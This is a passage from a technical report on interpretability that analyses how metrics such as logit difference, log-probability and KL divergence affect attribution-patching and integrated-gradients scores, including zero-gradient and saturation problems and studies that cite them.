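Some changes of metric don't change the ranking. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that if a method satisfies linearity and dummy, its scores depend on F only through the gradient of F. Adding a constant to the metric therefore leaves the scores unchanged, so KL divergence from the clean output gives the same scores as cross-entropy measured against the clean distribution. Dividing the logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs multiplies all the scores on a prompt by the same number.

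Linearity also means that averaging attribution scores over prompts gives the scores for the averaged metric. Positive effects on some prompts can then cancel negative effects on others. Apollo Research instead took the root mean square of the scores, which removes their signs, and accepted that the result no longer satisfies completeness.

### The metrics compared

Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the gradient of F. For components inside a network, the guarantee covers only the layers after them, since the components are part of the implementation. Using a raw logit as the metric is also a problem because adding the same function to every logit changes that logit's gradient but not the model's probabilities, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) observes.

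The table below compares the metrics. The second column concerns integrated gradients. The third concerns plain gradients on the clean run and covers only flatness caused by the metric. The fourth describes changes to the logits that don't affect the metric. Cross-entropy loss behaves like log-probability with the signs reversed.

| Metric | Completeness: scores add up to | Sensitivity of plain gradients | Dummy: changes that must score zero | Linearity: computable from logit scores? | Invariance: same probabilities, same scores? |
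|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Change in z(r), without limit | No flat regions | Any change to other tokens only | Yes | No |
| Logit difference | Change in z(r) − z(w), without limit | No flat regions | Any change to other tokens only; equal changes to r and w | Yes | Yes |
| Log-odds | Change in log-odds, without limit | No flat regions | Equal changes to all logits | No | Yes |
| Log-probability | Change in log p(r) | Nearly flat when p(r) is near 1 | Equal changes to all logits | No | Yes |
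| Probability | Change in p(r), at most 1 | Nearly flat when p(r) is near 0 or 1 | Equal changes to all logits | No | Yes |
| KL divergence | Change in distance from the clean output | Fails for every cause | Equal changes to all logits | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | Zero, so completeness fails | Fails for every cause | Equal changes to all logits | No | Yes |

### Do the axioms single out integrated gradients?

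Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that integrated gradients is the natural choice. They first claimed that only *path methods*, which integrate the gradient along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values. Later work found gaps in both steps.

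The first claim relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that in this setting costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Neither condition holds for neural networks. A path that doubles back on itself satisfies all four axioms but can produce negative scores that no average of one-directional paths could.

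Adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity repairs the theorem. The axiom requires that no feature have a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers F. With this axiom, the only remaining methods for smooth functions are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Apollo Research's argument that integrated gradients is the only method to behave sensibly under changes of coordinates starts from the original theorem, so it needs a similar repair.

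The second claim is false as stated. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight whenever two features have equal values at both ends and curved otherwise. The resulting method treats interchangeable features alike but differs from integrated gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a practical method with an adaptive path that also preserves this symmetry.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) proves that, among methods that use a single one-directional path, only integrated gradients both preserves symmetry and gives the same scores after a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness without assuming a path. For analytic functions, which are very smooth, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity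 and *symmetric monotonicity*. Under symmetric monotonicity, if a function F is never steeper in one feature than a function G (possibly the same function) is in another, the first feature's score per unit of change must not exceed the second's. Uniqueness for networks with ReLUs requires a slightly stronger set of axioms.

Each result depends on an extra axiom that a researcher may reasonably reject. The Shapley value is the main alternative to integrated gradients. It adds the features one at a time, records the change each one causes, and averages these changes over every possible order. It satisfies all five axioms listed above and preserves symmetry, but it averages over many paths instead of using one. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan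 and colleagues called the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

The metric affects how much this choice matters. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved that for a smooth function F, completeness, dummy and linearity force the scores to equal the gradient times the change in each feature, plus a remainder. If the method also responds continuously to changes in F, the maximum size of the remainder is proportional to the largest curvature of F. They take this as evidence that the axioms are too restrictive, and keep only linearity in their own framework.

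For a linear function, the remainder is zero and all methods that satisfy these axioms give the same scores. In the three-component example, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give A, B and C scores of 3, 0 and 1 for the logit difference. For probability, integrated gradients gives A a score of 0.436 and the Shapley value gives it 0.461. In a real network, the methods can also give different scores for the logit difference, because the network itself is nonlinear.

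## Why does divergence from the clean output give every component a score of zero?

KL divergence from the clean output is at its minimum, zero, on the clean run. A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so attribution patching from the clean run gives every component a score of zero.

### The proof

KL divergence is never negative, because log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive number u. Let q be the clean distribution and p the distribution after some change to the model. Then

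KL = −Σₜ q(t) log [p(t)/q(t)] ≥ −Σₜ q(t) [p(t)/q(t) − 1] = −Σₜ p(t) + Σₜ q(t) = 0.

Let a be a component's activation on the clean run, and let M(a + sδ) be the divergence after a patch in the direction δ, scaled by a number s. At s = 0 the divergence is zero. If M had a nonzero slope there, a small s of the opposite sign would make the divergence negative. Divergence can't be negative, so the slope is zero in every direction δ, and ∇M(a) = 0.

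The formula p − q for the gradient at the logits gives the same result, but the argument from the minimum is more general because it doesn't depend on softmax or on the layers between the component and the logits. It applies to every component on every prompt, so averaging over prompts still gives zero.

The same argument applies to any smooth metric that takes its lowest value on the clean run. One example is the squared error on the logits, ½‖z − z_clean‖², whose gradient z − z_clean is zero when z = z_clean. Another is the squared gap between the logit difference and its clean value, even though the logit difference itself has a constant, non-zero gradient with respect to the logits. The absolute gap has a corner at zero, so its gradient is undefined there, but automatic differentiation software usually returns zero, which again gives every component a score of zero.

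A metric can have this problem even if its lowest value isn't zero. Cross-entropy measured against the clean distribution equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so it is positive on the clean run but has no slope there. Ordinary cross-entropy loss doesn't have this problem because its target is the correct token rather than the model's own output. The model could nearly always predict that token better, so the loss has a slope.

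Exact patching can detect a component's effect on KL. In the worked example, removing component A raises the divergence by 0.310. The zero scores therefore come from the gradient rather than the metric itself.

### How Syed and colleagues met the problem

ACDC, the earlier method that EAP outperformed on average, works through a model's edges from the output back to the input. It corrupts each edge in turn and permanently removes it if the divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a threshold. Because ACDC compares values of the metric and never takes its gradient, the zero gradient at the minimum isn't a problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced ACDC, called KL divergence the "least flawed" of the metrics tested.

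Syed and colleagues could not follow this recommendation, because EAP takes its gradient on the clean run. They instead used the metrics from earlier circuit studies. The metric was logit difference for the indirect-object and Python documentation tasks. For the Greater-Than task, in which a model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it was the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones.

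They then tested how well each method recovered circuits that other researchers had found by hand. At each circuit size, they compared the share of correct edges found with the share of other edges wrongly included. EAP did best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third. EAP was therefore competitive without KL. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the metric mattered on the third task.

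EAP's scores for individual edges on the indirect-object task also made sense. Only six edges outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Corrupting edges from name mover heads mostly lowered the estimated logit difference, and corrupting edges from negative name mover heads mostly raised it, as their roles would suggest.

The new metrics did not make the estimates accurate. On the documentation task, EAP's estimates were about twice the exact effects. To investigate the largest outlier, Syed and colleagues gradually moved one edge from its clean value to its corrupted value. The logit difference rose fastest at the start, so extrapolating from the slope on the clean run overestimated the total rise. Logit difference adds no curvature, so this error came from the network. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend running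 EAP first, then ACDC.

### What the failure looks like in practice

In exact arithmetic, every score is zero. A program that keeps the 100 highest-scoring edges will still return 100 edges, but it will choose them by their order in memory or some other arbitrary rule.

In practice, rounding errors often turn the zero scores into tiny nonzero ones. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so an entry of p − q may come out as roughly 10⁻⁸ instead of zero. Suppose rounding leaves an output gradient of (6, 0, −6) × 10⁻⁸ in the three-token example. Removing A, B and C then gives scores of −18, −12 and 0, in units of 10⁻⁸, so A ranks first. If rounding instead leaves (0, 6, −6) × 10⁻⁸, the scores are 0, −12 and 6, and A ranks last. Dividing all scores by the largest magnitude makes them look ordinary in both cases.

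Such a ranking can be partly right, because each score is the rounding error multiplied by the component's effect on the logits. Components with large effects therefore tend to have large scores. Averaging absolute scores over many prompts strengthens this tendency.

This may explain a puzzling result in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The paper compared ACDC with HISP, a method for pruning attention heads. Its formula for HISP is the same as attribution patching from the clean run, except that it takes absolute values. With KL divergence as the metric, that formula gives zero for every component. Yet HISP recovered known circuits fairly well, as the areas under its curves show (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect):

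| Task | HISP with KL divergence | HISP with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Python documentation | 0.805 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | 0.693 | 0.706 |

The paper also normalized the scores within each layer, which would scale rounding errors up to a normal size. Alternatively, the code may have computed the gradient somewhere other than on the clean run. Either way, a decent benchmark score does not prove that the gradient carried a signal.

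*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a result that may reflect a milder form of the problem. It studies an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model in fine-tuning. Its metric is the KL divergence from the model with the adapter at full strength. The gradient of this metric is zero at full strength, but the paper uses integrated gradients rather than the gradient at that point alone. With one integration step, the difference of interest was 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With four steps, it was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.41). However, a single step can be inaccurate for any curved metric, so the zero gradient may not explain the low one-step result.

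Several checks can detect the failure:

- Inspect the gradient at the logits before backpropagating it. For a logit difference its length is √2, so a length near 10⁻⁷ is a clear warning.
- Repeat the calculation in double precision. A genuine gradient will barely change, but rounding errors will shrink by a factor of several hundred million.
- Patch a few components exactly, including some that are known to matter. Large effects beside negligible scores show that the gradient is blind.

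Checking whether the metric is zero on the clean run would miss cases like cross-entropy against the clean distribution. Zhang and Wang propose a more general diagnostic, the absolute value of the ratio of the second-order term ½δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate. A ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. They set the ratio to infinity when the first-order estimate is zero, so with KL on the clean run it would flag every component.

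### The second-order term

Since the first-order term is zero, the leading part of the effect is the second-order term. Let d be the change that a patch makes to the logits. Substituting the softmax formula into the KL divergence gives

KL = log Σₜ q(t) exp d(t) − Σₜ q(t) d(t).

Expanding the exponential and the logarithm for small d gives

KL ≈ ½ [Σₜ q(t) d(t)² − (Σₜ q(t) d(t))²] = ½ dᵀ(diag(q) − qqᵀ)d

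where diag(q) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bracket is the variance of the logit change across tokens, weighted by their clean probabilities. If a patch adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, as it should be.

The matrix diag(q) − qqᵀ is the Fisher information of the softmax distribution, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in its logits. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same expansion, and *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) uses a version of it to approximate KL divergence with less computation.

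In the worked example, the term gives every component a non-zero score:

| Component removed | True rise in KL | First-order estimate | Second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adds 3 to "Mary") | 0.310 | 0 | 0.107 |
| B (adds 2 to both names) | 0.028 | 0 | 0.013 |
| C (takes 1 from "John") | 0.012 | 0 | 0.009 |

The ranking is correct, but the estimate for A is almost three times too small. For a change x in the logit of "Mary" alone, the second-order term is ½x²p(1 − p), where p is her clean probability. The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as the model becomes certain, so this remedy also works less well when the model is confident. Suppose the clean logit of "Mary" were 10 instead of 5, and A supplied 8 of those points. Removing A would leave the same logits as before (2, 1 and 0) and raise the divergence by 0.406, but the second-order term would predict only 0.005.

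The matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to an activation normally includes a term from the network's own curvature, weighted by the output gradient g. On the clean run g is zero, so this term disappears, leaving Jᵀ(diag(q) − qqᵀ)J. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point this out for input tokens in *Jacobian Scopes*. The network's curvature still affects the higher-order terms, which matter for large patches.

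Computing the term for every component is harder than ordinary attribution patching. It can be rewritten as

½ Σₜ q(t) [(eₜ − q) · d]².

If d is the linear approximation Jδ, the expression in brackets is the attribution patching score for the log-probability of token t. The second-order term is therefore half the weighted average of the squared scores over the vocabulary, and each token's score needs its own backward pass.

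Sampling a few tokens from the model's output would save compute, but it works badly when the model is confident. In the worked example, the two tokens other than "Mary" contribute about 98% of A's second-order term, but sampling would pick one of them only about once in 41 draws.

Liu and colleagues use a different shortcut called Fisher Scope. They find the single direction in the model's final hidden state that changes the output distribution most, then use one backward pass to measure how strongly each input token can move the state in that direction. They tested the method on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, one for predicting the last word of a passage and one for translation. In each test, they deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how much the correct token's log-probability fell.

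The better of Fisher Scope and a related method beat the best established method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other. Many of the margins were small. For example, on word prediction with LLaMA-3.2 1B, Fisher Scope scored −1.32 and gradient times input scored −1.28 (lower is better).

These results show that the curvature of KL contains useful information about causes even where its slope contains none. However, Fisher Scope measures how sensitive the output is to any small change in a token. It does not use a corrupted prompt, so it does not estimate the effect of a patch.

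### Taking the gradient on the corrupted run

Another solution keeps the metric but computes the gradient on the corrupted run. The output there differs from the clean one, so the gradient with respect to the logits, p_corrupted − q, is not zero. When A is missing, the corrupted logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the gradient is (−0.310, 0.227, 0.083). Restoring A adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", so the predicted change in KL is −0.931, while the true change is −0.310.

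The predicted fall is impossible, since the divergence starts at only 0.310 and cannot become negative. The prediction is too large because the slope shrinks to zero as the output approaches the clean one. KL divergence is a convex function of the logits, so it always lies on or above its tangent. If the network is linear, the gradient therefore never underestimates a fall in KL or overestimates a rise.

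This bias can change the ranking of components. A component that adds 6 to the logit of "Mary" would score twice as high as A, with a predicted fall of 1.862. But its true fall would be only 0.260, less than A's, because it would overshoot the clean output.

The corrupted prompt also determines which tokens' logits affect the scores. If it swaps the names, so that the logits are 1 for "Mary", 5 for "John" and 0 for the third token, the gradient of the divergence is (−0.958, 0.958, 0). This is a multiple of the gradient of the logit difference, so on that prompt both metrics rank all components identically and give a score of zero to a head that raises both names' logits equally.

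The order of the two distributions matters on the corrupted run but not on the clean run. When the corrupted run is confident in a wrong answer, the gradient stays large if the clean distribution comes first, as in this report's definition, but approaches zero with growing confidence if the order is reversed. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), a study of how to make a trained model forget, proves both limits for a fixed reference distribution.

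A gradient on the corrupted run estimates the effect of denoising, whereas EAP estimates the effect of noising. These effects can differ even when both are computed exactly, so moving the gradient to the corrupted run avoids the zero scores but no longer estimates the effect of noising.

Nanda's original version of attribution patching already took its gradient on the corrupted run, so KL would not have produced zero scores there. Nanda preferred this direction for another reason. Showing that one clean activation is enough to restore the answer is, in Nanda's view, much stronger evidence than showing that corrupting the activation does damage.

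A researcher can estimate the effect of noising without hitting the zero gradient by measuring divergence from the corrupted output instead. On the clean run, the gradient of this metric is q − p_corrupted, and a patch that moves the output towards the corrupted one lowers the divergence. Removing A is predicted to lower it by 0.931 and actually lowers it by 0.621. The more common solution is EAP-IG with KL divergence (EAP-IG-KL), which *Beyond Patching* still includes among its methods. Hanna and colleagues note that it avoids the zero gradient by using inputs blended between the two prompts.

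## When does a confident prediction hide its causes?

KL divergence from the clean output has a zero gradient only where the output matches the clean one. Log-probability and probability have a milder version of the problem on any run in which the model is confident. As the right token's probability approaches 1, their gradients shrink towards zero, and every component's score shrinks with them. This is saturation at the output. (A network can also saturate internally, which a change of metric does not fix.)

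### The confidence factors

Let p be the correct token's probability and s its log-odds, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The earlier formulas for the output gradients imply that a component's score for log-probability is 1 − p times its score for log-odds, and its score for probability is p(1 − p) times its score for log-odds. Both factors depend only on the model's confidence, so they are the same for every component.

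| Probability of the right token | Log-odds | Factor for log-probability, 1 − p | Factor for probability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When the model is confidently right, 1 − p is close to exp(−s), where p is the probability of the correct answer and s is its log-odds. Each extra unit of log-odds therefore divides the slopes of both probability and log-probability by about 2.7. When the model is confidently wrong, probability is almost flat again, but log-probability is at its steepest.

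### What the factors do to an average over prompts

The factor cannot change the ranking on a single prompt, but it weights each prompt in an average over prompts. With probability as the metric, a prompt at p = 0.5 gets about 25 times the weight of one at p = 0.99 (0.25 against 0.0099). With log-probability, it gets 50 times the weight.

Log-probability also weights failures heavily. One prompt where the right token has probability 0.01 counts as much as 99 prompts where it has probability 0.99. A researcher who averages over prompts that the model mostly gets right may therefore be ranking components largely by what they do when the model fails.

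Suppose a set has nine prompts at p = 0.99 and one at p = 0.5. Component D adds 2 to the log-odds on each of the nine confident prompts, and component E adds 1 on the tenth. Neither affects the other prompts. The table gives the average fall in each metric when each component is removed on its own, first as estimated from the gradient and then as exact patching would measure it.

| Metric | D, gradient | E, gradient | D, exact | E, exact |
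|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.054 | 0.023 |

D has 18 times as much effect on the log-odds as E, but the gradients of log-probability and probability both rank E first. Exact patching puts D first for probability, so the gradient caused that error. E stays narrowly ahead for log-probability even with exact patching, so a better estimate would not put D first.

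The weighting is appropriate when a researcher wants to know where a small intervention would change the model's probabilities, since prompts on which no small intervention can change them should count for little. It becomes misleading when the question is which components produce the answer, because the model's confidence may result from those components working well.

Dividing each prompt's log-probability scores by 1 − p removes the weighting, and for a one-token answer it gives the log-odds scores exactly. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits is safer, because in single precision p rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17, and the division then fails.

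### Two early illustrations

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, the finite-difference method mentioned earlier. It illustrates saturation with a network whose output is σ(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−y)), where y = x₁ + x₂ and both inputs have a baseline of 0. DeepLIFT gives the following scores.

| Inputs x₁ and x₂ | Output σ(y) | Scores when explaining σ(y) | Scores when explaining y |
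|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 0 | Almost 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| 100 and 100 | Almost 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

From the first case to the second, x₁ doubles but its DeepLIFT score halves. Multiplying the gradient by x₁ works much worse, giving a score of only about 10⁻²⁰ in the first case. DeepLIFT avoids such tiny scores, but its scores must add up to the change in the output. The output rises only from 0.5 to 1, so the scores total just 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that comparing scores for σ(y) across inputs can be misleading, so they computed scores for y instead, which is the log-odds when there are two classes.

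In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda showed the same effect in a language model. They plotted several metrics, layer by layer, for a patching experiment in GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Log-probability flattened after layer 17 and probability after layer 18. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference also produced a jump in probability, as the factor p(1 − p) predicts when the probability is passing through the middle of its range.

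They describe log-probability as saturating once the right answer becomes the model's top guess. The factor 1 − p suggests that saturation comes later. A top guess with a probability of 0.4 still has 60% of the maximum slope, and the slope falls to 10% of the maximum only at 0.9. Their summary table is closer to this, with log-probability tracking confidence linearly except near p = 1. The plot illustrates the problem, but it covers only one prompt, so it does not measure how often saturation changes a conclusion.

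### A controlled test on training data

The most direct test of the confidence factor comes from data attribution, which traces a model's answer to the training documents responsible for it. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark in which they knew the responsible documents in advance. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so it could have learned each fact only from the documents containing it.

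One task uses documents to teach the model new functions that each return a constant value. Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated unit tests. The test questions have the form "The output of f(67) is", which none of these documents use. A harder version adds one distractor for each document, a single line in exactly the form of the question that ends in the same answer but is about a different function.

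In the main experiments, the model learns each of 50 facts from N documents, with N between 1 and 50. For each question, an attribution method ranks all training documents. Its score, Recall@N, is the share of the N correct documents that appear among the N highest-ranked.

Most of the methods are based on influence functions, which estimate how giving a document more weight in training would change the loss on a question. The estimate is

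influence = ∇L(question)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

where the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters and H now contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Grad-Dot, the simplest method, leaves out H and takes the dot product of the two gradients. EK-FAC uses an efficient approximation of H.

A document's loss is the average cross-entropy of its tokens. The gradient of each token's cross-entropy is the gradient of its negative log-odds multiplied by a confidence factor, 1 − p, where p is that token's probability.

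After fine-tuning, the model may predict the token that states the fact with near certainty, particularly if the document repeats it. That token then contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient, while harder-to-predict tokens keep most of their weight. Yu and colleagues removed this weighting by using the gradient of each token's negative log-odds. They also tried averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document.

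Grad-Dot's results on a model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact illustrate the two changes. The method had to find 50 correct documents among 5,000, so a random ranking would have a recall of 0.01.

| Loss for the documents | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

With cross-entropy over all tokens, Grad-Dot did no better than chance. Each change helped on its own, and together they gave a perfect result.

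The second task shows which tokens the factor had hidden. The task is to learn rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch, according to one property of each object. Under cross-entropy, the highest-scoring tokens were disproportionately object names, whereas under log-odds they were the queue names, which are the answers to the test questions. For one question, switching to log-odds moved a correct document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12.

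Six methods could score individual tokens and normally used cross-entropy. Making both changes raised their recall, averaged across all tasks and settings, by 35 (TrackStar) to 72 (Grad-Dot) percentage points.

### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

These gains combine the effects of changing the loss and selecting tokens. A few methods cannot score individual tokens, so Yu and colleagues changed only the loss for them. On the function task without distractors, this raised average recall from 0.21 to 1.00 for TracIn, which sums gradient products over several stages of training, and from 0.23 to 1.00 for SOURCE, a related method. The confidence factor was therefore the main obstacle for both methods on this task.

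With distractors, changing the loss had a much smaller effect. TracIn's recall went only from 0.05 to 0.06. Averages over all values of N show the same pattern for two of the other methods:

| Document score, with distractors | Grad-Dot | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average of all tokens | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Cross-entropy, top tokens only | At most 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Negative log-odds, average of all tokens | 0.05 | 0.18 |
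| Negative log-odds, sum of all tokens | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Negative log-odds, top ten tokens | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Much of the remaining difficulty came from document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 250, so averaging dilutes a few informative tokens far more in the real document. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them solved most of the problem without selecting any tokens. Grad-Dot's recall of 0.35 with log-odds alone in the earlier example was unusually high, since its average was 0.05.

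The choice of loss mattered less for EK-FAC. Selecting its top tokens raised recall to 0.87 even under cross-entropy, so the confidence factor had weakened the signal from the useful tokens but had not hidden it.

On the sorting task, even EK-FAC, the best gradient method, improved its recall only from 0.19 to 0.55. BM25, a keyword search, averaged at least 0.96 on every task because the questions shared distinctive words with the right documents. A method with high recall on this benchmark has therefore recovered links that are also visible in the text.

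A retraining test gives stronger evidence of causation. On the existing FTRACE-TREX benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found documents that mattered more. When the most documents were removed, using log-odds increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, a 4.9-fold gain before rounding. With both changes, the fall increased from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

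Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, changing the results by at most six points in either direction once the loss was log-odds. So the benefit of removing the confidence factor carried over to a second benchmark more clearly than the benefit of selecting tokens.

### TRAK used log-odds and then put the factor back

TRAK, introduced in 2023, had already used log-odds for a different purpose. Its approximation of H requires writing the loss as a function of a single model output. With log-odds s as that output, cross-entropy becomes

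−log p = log(1 + exp(−s)),

which is the loss used in logistic regression. TRAK takes gradients of s, so they contain no confidence factor. But the slope of this loss with respect to s is −(1 − p), and TRAK accounts for that by multiplying each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This correction brings the factor back for the document as a whole.

Yu and colleagues discovered the benefit of log-odds when removing this correction in an experiment improved the results. The effect depended on whether the documents differed in confidence. Removing the correction raised the average recall of the larger of two TRAK versions only from 0.76 to 0.79 without distractors, but from 0.00 to 0.40 with them.

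The model had memorized the real documents, so their correction was only 0.007 to 0.009. It predicted the distractors less well, and their correction was 0.17 to 0.20. The correction thus favored the distractors by a factor of about 20 or more, and a distractor ranked first for every question.

The theory of influence functions calls for the gradient of cross-entropy, because the model trained on cross-entropy. This gradient correctly implies that a memorized document would change the parameters very little if training continued for one more step. Deleting the document and retraining is a different intervention, because it also removes the document's effect early in training, when the gradients of its tokens may have been large. The model may be confident about those tokens only because it trained on them. This could explain why using log-odds in TRAK predicts the results of retraining better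 despite departing from the theory, although Yu and colleagues do not test that explanation.

### From parameters to activations

The factor 1 − p arises at the logits, before the parameters or activations enter the calculation, so it is exact for both data attribution and attribution patching, no matter how nonlinear the network is.

The lower limit on the length of the log-odds gradient also applies only to the gradient with respect to the logits. Yu and colleagues point out that it gives no lower limit for the gradient with respect to the parameters, because changing the parameters may barely change the logits. The same is true of activations.

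The large improvements in recall may not carry over to circuit tasks, because a typical circuit task contains one prediction and a document contains hundreds. The factors change which tokens dominate the gradient within a document, and they also change the ranking between documents. On a prompt with a one-token answer, all components share one factor, so only averaging can change their ranking.

The experiment also changed the loss for the documents, which has no counterpart in a circuit study. In data attribution, the question plays the role of the prompt, and the loss on its answer plays the role of the behavioral metric. Yu and colleagues kept log-odds for that loss throughout. Switching it to cross-entropy would have multiplied all the scores for a given question by the same number, leaving every ranking unchanged.

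Memorized documents are also an extreme case. Their average factor was below 0.01, whereas GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 0.49 on the indirect-object task. Factors probably vary less between prompts on that task than between memorized documents and distractors. Larger models on easy tasks may come closer to the extreme.

The factor causes an additional problem for activations. An influence function concerns a small change in a document's weight, but a patch can change an activation a lot, and the factor changes as the activation does. This is why the gradient's estimate of component A's effect on log-probability was 5.2 times too small in the earlier example.

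### Normalizing each example

Some methods cancel the confidence factor by rescaling the scores for each example. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that combine several kinds of data, such as heart scans and patient records, when some of the data are missing. Its method fills in the missing parts with estimates and scores each piece of the input by the gradient times the change that would remove it. The classifier then gives less weight to low-scoring pieces.

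They chose the logit of the predicted class as the metric because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks when the classifier is confident. They support this choice with a derivation but report no experiments with cross-entropy, so their accuracy figures don't show how much the choice matters.

The factor would probably have made no difference in many cases, because of how they normalize the scores. When an input has more than three pieces, as in four of their six benchmarks, they subtract the mean score for that input and divide by the standard deviation. This cancels any positive factor common to all the pieces, so log-probability and log-odds would give identical results unless the standard deviation fell below a floor of 10⁻⁶. The logit could still give different results, because it ignores the competing classes.

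Rescaling can help even when the metric is a logit. Shi and colleagues found that omitting rescaling lowered AUC, a measure of classification quality, by 1.94 and 1.67 points on the two heart-disease benchmarks. The size of the scores evidently varied between inputs for reasons other than the confidence factor.

### How far the factor matters in a recent circuit study

Researchers still use log-probability in circuit studies. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and multiple-choice science questions. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct answer, summed over its tokens.

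All five models get every indirect-object example right and score at least 98% on a multiple-choice task about the colors of objects. Accuracy is not the same as confidence, but plain attribution patching from the clean run could well involve small factors on these tasks. Several features of the study reduce the problem.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani rank the components by score and keep a fixed percentage. In their main results they keep the top 10%, and a component joins the task's circuit if it is kept in at least half of the examples. Each example therefore counts equally, however confident the model is. Averaging the raw scores would have given the uncertain examples more influence.

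Li and Subramani find circuits with two methods. One, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the change in activation by a gradient computed as if the attention weights and normalization scales were constants. They take this gradient on the corrupted prompt, which has a different correct answer, so the original answer's probability p should be low and 1 − p close to 1. Even if it were not, the factor 1 − p would not affect which components they keep when the answer is one token.

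The other method, EAP-IG, averages gradients at five points, which lie 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. It leaves out the clean prompt itself, where saturation is usually worst. But the factor differs from point to point, so it does not cancel. Suppose the log-odds of the answer rise steadily from −5 on the corrupted prompt to 5 on the clean one. The factors at the five points are then 0.99, 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. The first three points carry 89% of the total weight, compared with 60% if the metric were log-odds, so components that matter mainly near the clean prompt would score lower.

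The problem that Yu and colleagues found in documents also occurs in answers with several tokens. Each token has its own factor, so a token that the model predicts easily from the earlier part of the answer adds little to the score. This could affect addition in models that split a number into several tokens, but it should not affect the multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is a single letter.

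Li and Subramani's main conclusion probably does not depend on the factor. They found that circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are not specific to their tasks. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost by disabling its own circuit with the average loss from disabling the other tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG, disabling the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. With RelP, where the factor should have little influence, the difference was 5.4 points. Both differences are small compared with those for circuits made of individual neurons, which were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

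Which components belong to the circuits is less certain. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). The confidence factor may contribute to the low overlap, but the methods also compute their gradients differently and at different points, so this comparison cannot isolate its effect.

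## Which components do bounded and threshold metrics miss?

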